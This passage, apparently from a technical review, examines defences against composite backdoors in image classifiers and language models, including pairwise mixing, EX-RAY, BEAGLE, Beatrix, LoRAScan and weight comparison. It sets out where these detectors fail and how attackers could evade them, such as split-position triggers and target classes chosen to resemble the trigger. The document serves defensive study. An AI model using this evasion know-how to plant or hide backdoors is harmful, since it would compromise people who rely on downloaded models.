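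*Patronus* (2025) searches pre-trained language models for triggers, and it found single tokens more easily than whole words. In several models trained with multiple triggers, it also found triggers that nobody had planted. Such accidental triggers would help a defender, who needs only one way to set off the backdoor. But if any one of the planted triggers was enough to set it off, the search never had to find two features that work only together.

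Some searches also rule out a trigger split across different parts of the prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* looks for the sequence of tokens that makes the output most harmful when placed in front of the prompt. It fixes the position because position made almost no difference in the backdoors it examined. But in Huang's fully trained models, the two keys don't activate the backdoor when both are in the same part of the prompt, so a search that inserts all its tokens in one place could try both keys without activating it.

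## Which defenses do find composite backdoors, and why?

The defenses that have found composite backdoors don't assume that the trigger is small. Some combine ordinary images, check which class a large trigger resembles, or learn from a previously caught attack. Others examine what happens inside the network when the full trigger is present. Most of the direct evidence comes from CIFAR-10 classifiers, and no test used more than 20 backdoored networks.

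### Mixing classes in pairs

Lin and colleagues proposed a test along with their attack. It involves no search, because the defender makes possible triggers directly:

1. Join two clean pictures from random classes with a mixer.
2. Record the label that the network gives the result.
3. Repeat this many times, and count how often each label comes up when a given class is in the mixture.
4. Look for a label that comes up unusually often with two different classes, and turn the excess into a score for the whole network.

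If the network often labels mixtures containing an airplane as "bird", and does the same with mixtures containing an automobile, the defender suspects that the two together produce "bird". On CIFAR-10, a threshold on this score separated six backdoored networks from four clean ones, although the researchers picked the threshold after seeing the scores. When they gave the defender the full validation set, the test also caught every backdoored network from their training experiments, including one whose backdoor worked only 22.5% of the time.

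The defender has to know how the attacker mixed the pictures. The scores were low when the test used a diagonal cut instead of the one used in training. That is a serious weakness for small pictures, where the cut determines which parts of an object remain. It may matter less for faces, since the face backdoor also worked on composites made by hand in Photoshop.

Lin's group didn't complete the test on their face recogniser because it would have taken more than 11 hours. A rough calculation shows why. In CIFAR-10, a random partner for an airplane is an automobile one time in ten, so a backdoor with an 80.8% success rate makes the model classify about 8% of airplane mixtures as birds. With 1,283 people, a trigger person is paired with the right partner once in 1,283 mixtures, and only 0.07% of that person's mixtures trigger the backdoor. Getting ten such mixtures for each person would take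 about 10 million mixtures in total.

Longer triggers are harder to find, because the 1,283 people form about 822,000 pairs but 351 million groups of three. The published test handles only pairs, and only keys that are themselves classes. Rain and a white square aren't on the list of traffic signs, so the test wouldn't try mixing them.

### Checking what a large trigger is made of

Neural Cleanse and ABS look for small triggers because pasting enough of a bird onto any picture makes even a clean network label it "bird". *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) let ABS recover triggers of up to 600 pixels, more than half of a CIFAR-10 picture, and ran it on 20 clean networks and five with composite backdoors planted using Lin's published code. ABS flagged the five backdoored networks but also all 20 clean ones.

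With enough room, the search finds patterns that force the target label in a network with a composite backdoor. But it also finds them in clean networks, and the scanner can't distinguish the two.

EX-RAY separates the two by comparing features. Suppose a recovered trigger turns frogs into "bird". Let f and b be one layer's activations for a real frog and a real bird, and let M be a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron. EX-RAY looks for the smallest mask for which the rest of the network gives these labels:

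(1 − M)·f + M·b → "bird"

M·f + (1 − M)·b → "frog"

Swapping the selected activations therefore swaps the labels, so the mask marks the neurons that distinguish frogs from birds. EX-RAY then computes a second mask in the same way, between the frogs and the same frogs with the trigger added. It treats the trigger as natural if the two masks overlap enough:

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

Here β is a threshold between 0 and 1. If one mask selects five neurons and the other four, and they share three, the overlap is 3/4. The search for a mask is partly random and uses few clean pictures, so EX-RAY also tries each mask in the other's place. If the swaps still work more than 80% of the time, it again treats the trigger as natural.

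The masks agree for a natural "bird" trigger because it consists of bird features, whereas a composite trigger consists of airplane and automobile features, which have little to do with the difference between frogs and birds. A composite backdoor adds no new feature for a scanner to find, but EX-RAY detects that the existing features it reuses belong to the wrong class.

In Liu and colleagues' example, the recovered trigger contains parts of a car, such as wheels, but they don't mention any parts of an airplane. The search may have started from pictures of airplanes, so that it only had to add the car features. This is a guess, because they don't name the starting class.

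EX-RAY kept all five correct detections and cleared 16 of the 20 clean networks, which raised accuracy from 20% to 84%. Five backdoored networks are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, since a method that misses 40% of composite backdoors would still catch all five about 8% of the time. The 20% false alarm rate is better supported, because EX-RAY flagged similar shares of clean networks (3 of 20 and 3 of 17) in tests on two other backdoors with large triggers. In competition data with thousands of models, it removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms but also discarded up to 30% of the correct detections.

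EX-RAY discards a real backdoor when the trigger looks like the target class. In one competition model, the trigger was a red polygon, and a red border was also a main difference between the victim and target classes. An attacker with a composite trigger could exploit this by choosing a target class that resembles the trigger's features. A trigger made of two people's faces, with a third person as the target, might already be such a case, since any two faces have more in common than a car and a bird. EX-RAY's composite test covered only the combination of an airplane and an automobile.

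An attacker could also train the network so that triggered pictures produce activations like those of the target class. Liu and colleagues tried this with an ordinary patch. At the strongest usable setting of the attack, EX-RAY could still catch the backdoored network only by also flagging 65% of clean networks, but the attack lowered the backdoored network's accuracy from 89% to 82%. Lin's contrastive loss similarly makes the activations of composites more like those of real birds. EX-RAY still detected composite backdoors, perhaps because that loss shapes a different layer from the one EX-RAY examines.

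### Learning from an attack that somebody has caught

*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) uses a known attack to find others of the same type. The analyst has a backdoored network, ten pictures that contain the trigger and 100 clean ones. BEAGLE uses an image generator to split each triggered picture into a clean picture and a trigger. It repeats this for other networks known to be backdoored, groups similar triggers, and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of properties such as size and position.

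These numbers change how a scanner searches new networks. For each property f, BEAGLE adds a penalty to the search:

penalty = 0 if f is within μ ± 1.04σ, and δ·|f − μ| otherwise

The constant δ sets the strength of the penalty, and the range covers about the middle 70% of the caught triggers. Neural Cleanse always looks for a smaller trigger, whereas this scanner looks for one like those already caught, even if they are large.

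Cheng's group tested this on 20 CIFAR-10 networks with composite backdoors and 20 clean ones, after BEAGLE had learned from three other networks with composite backdoors. ABS alone found 5 of the 20 backdoors and raised no false alarms. With BEAGLE, it found 17 and wrongly flagged two clean networks, so accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.88. Lin's group had reported that ABS found none of their composite backdoors, but it apparently finds some when tested on more networks.

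It isn't clear that the scanner had to find two keys. As their example of a composite trigger, Cheng and colleagues describe an airplane that appears in a picture of a truck and makes the network report a bird. BEAGLE represents the triggered picture as

x·(1 − m) + t·m

where x is the original picture, t is the pasted object and m marks where it goes. The truck is then part of x, and only the airplane is part of the trigger. A scanner that starts from pictures of trucks has one object to find. The triggers that BEAGLE extracted from the caught pictures worked on 94% of clean test pictures, but the researchers don't break this figure down by class or report how often an airplane alone was enough.

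BEAGLE also needs examples of the right type of attack. Cheng's group tested it on a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the picture, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A scanner built from examples of patches was right 50% of the time, one built from colour filters 53%, and one built from warped pictures 93%. Such examples are harder to get for composite triggers. Attackers choose these triggers partly because they seldom go off by accident, so users report fewer strange results and analysts have fewer cases to learn from.

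Poisoned training data also contains full triggers. *CBPF* uses composite behaviour to filter out this data before training. But that helps only people who have the training set, and someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't.

| Method | Access to the network | What else the defender needs | Composite backdoors found | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise mixing | outputs | clean pictures and the attacker's mixing rule | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
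| EX-RAY with ABS | activations and weights | clean pictures of every class | 5 of 5 | 4 of 20 |
| BEAGLE with ABS | activations and weights | clean pictures, plus three caught networks with triggered pictures | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

These tests contained far more backdoored networks than a real collection would. If one network in 100 had a composite backdoor, about one in 13 flagged networks would have one at BEAGLE's rates, and about one in 21 at EX-RAY's. Such flags could still help decide which networks to examine by hand. None of the three tests came with false trigger rates for the networks it scanned, so the detection rates may include some networks in which one key was enough to set off the backdoor.

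### Activations that don't fit the label

A defender can also wait for the attacker to supply the trigger. A composite backdoor gives the correct label when only one key is present, but when it fires, the label and the features inside the network no longer agree:

| | Airplane alone | Airplane and automobile |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "airplane" | "bird" |
| Main features in the network | airplane | airplane and automobile |
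| Do they agree? | yes | no |

A composite backdoor can defeat a trigger search and still be detectable in use. The search starts with neither trigger feature and has to find both, with little guidance from the model's output along the way. A detector that examines incoming pictures doesn't have to search for the features, because a picture that triggers the backdoor already contains both.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, describe a detector of this kind. Beatrix records how strongly pairs of features are active together. If aᵢₖ is the activation of feature i at position k, the entry for features i and j is

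Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖaⱼₖ

The full table of these entries is called a Gram matrix. Beatrix also raises the activations to higher powers before multiplying them, which gives the strongest ones more weight. It learns which values are normal for each class from a small set of clean pictures, then flags a new picture if its values are unusual for the label the network gave it.

Multiplying two feature activations looks well suited to detecting a composite trigger. If one feature responds to airplanes and another to automobiles, and both have strength 1 in a triggered picture, their product is 1. In a picture of a real bird, where each might have strength 0.1, the product is 0.01. But the formula multiplies activations at the same position, so the product could stay near zero in an early layer, where an airplane on the left and a car on the right activate different positions. A later layer should show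 the combination better because each position covers more of the picture. Beatrix may detect the trigger even without the product, because strong airplane features alone are already unusual in a picture labelled "bird".

Beatrix's main experiments used triggers that differ from picture to picture. In one experiment, Beatrix looked for the infected class in backdoored traffic-sign networks and reached an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.33 for ABS and 0.12 for Neural Cleanse. It was also tested on detecting individual triggered pictures. It caught 99.8% of them on traffic signs, with almost no false alarms, and 99.0% on CIFAR-10, where the published precision implies that it also flagged about 5% of clean pictures.

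Like composite triggers, those triggers don't rely on a single small patch that sets off the backdoor on every picture. But they don't combine separate keys, so the figures can't be applied to composite backdoors. The defender also needs access to the network's internal activations, which ordinary customers of an online service don't have.

### When one key is already in the picture

Hua Ma's group, which is not the group that built Beatrix, created the backdoor that combines a white square with rain or glasses. They argue that defences of this general type should work on composite triggers, and report that existing defences could detect a composite backdoor they tested.

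Their argument rests on what they call class dependence. A backdoor has this property if adding the trigger to any picture from an affected class produces the target label:

f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = yₜ, for every x in those classes

Here f is the network, y is the correct label, yₜ is the target label and T adds the whole trigger. Lin's composite backdoors roughly satisfy this condition, since adding both trigger people to a photograph of somebody else usually produced the target label. Pictures from many different classes therefore get the same label for the same reason, so a defence that compares pictures within a class has a consistent pattern to look for.

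Their own backdoor doesn't have this property, because the white square works only on pictures that already show rain. If a tenth of a defender's clean pictures show rain, adding exactly the right square will change only about 10% of the labels. Neural Cleanse requires a trigger to change more than 99%, so it would reject the correct square even if its search found it. Ma's group tried eleven defences against this backdoor, including Neural Cleanse, ABS, STRIP and Beatrix, and concluded that none was robust.

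But a white square plus rain is also an AND. Both backdoors require two features at once, and under the definition they differ only in whether T has to add both features or one is already present. If the defender's search could add rain as well as a square, this backdoor would be class-dependent too. The result therefore suggests that composite triggers are easier to detect when the defender's method can add every required feature, not that they are easy to detect in general.

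Beatrix's failure is harder to explain in this way, because a detector that examines incoming pictures gets the rain and the square together. The negative samples might be part of the reason, because they put the white square into correctly labelled pictures. The network learns from them that a square is compatible with ordinary labels, so its response to the square may stand out less. Such a detector can catch the attack when the full trigger is present, but it won't always do so.

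The favourable result for composites also calls for caution because the copy of the composite attack that Ma's group trained on handwritten digits reduced clean accuracy much more than Lin's own versions did. This may have made it easier to detect.

### Prompts and weights in language models

An attacker has to send both words to use a two-word backdoor, so a filter that checks prompts receives the full trigger. The prompt filters that Huang and colleagues tried still failed, because a composite trigger doesn't have to produce the signs those filters check for.

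A filter that reads activations has more information to use. Beatrix's developers tested theirs on BERT models that classify toxic comments. When set to flag 5% of clean comments, it caught 89.8% of those in which the attacker had replaced letters with look-alike characters and 75.2% of those with a trigger sentence written by another language model. Both rates are clearly lower than those for images. In the Gaperon models, a single internal feature identified the French trigger perfectly, but the researchers selected that feature using prompts that contained the trigger, which a defender wouldn't have.

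LoRAScan, Obidov and Guo's detector for models with downloaded LoRA adapters, also works one prompt at a time, and the benchmark they used includes a composite attack. Detecting such an attack matters in practice because real attackers would send complete triggers, but it can't show that the model needs every part of the trigger. Every triggered prompt contains all the parts, so a filter that had learned to spot only one of them would score equally well.

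Partial triggers would therefore test the filter as well as the backdoor. Suppose a filter rejects any prompt that contains "instantly". It will stop every attack that uses the pair "instantly" and "frankly", but it will also reject harmless requests to make something load instantly. Ordinary clean prompts may contain the word too rarely for these mistakes to noticeably raise the false alarm rate. A better test set would have equal numbers of prompts with both keys, with each key alone, and with neither.

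A defender can also inspect the model's weights. Training changed them so that the model answers partial triggers normally, and those changes remain in the file whatever prompt the model receives. Someone with the original model can isolate the changes by subtracting its weights from the suspect model's. A LoRA adapter doesn't require this subtraction, because it contains only the changes.

Yang and colleagues' three-key backdoor is the easiest to find, because planting it changed only the embeddings of the trigger words. A defender who had the classifier from before and after this step could compare the two embedding tables and identify "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" from the rows that differed, without running the model. The negative samples would not prevent this, because they affect how the model responds to a partial trigger and not which rows the attacker changed.

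Real cases would be harder. The attacker would publish only the finished classifier, so the defender would have to compare it with the public version of BERT. Ordinary training on film reviews may have changed many other embeddings, so the keys would stand out only if theirs had moved unusually far. Most attackers also train more of the model than a few embeddings. In Huang's models, "instantly" and "frankly" could keep their old embeddings while later layers learned to respond to the pair. The defender would see that the weights had changed, as they do in any fine-tuning, but would still have to work out which inputs the change was meant to affect.
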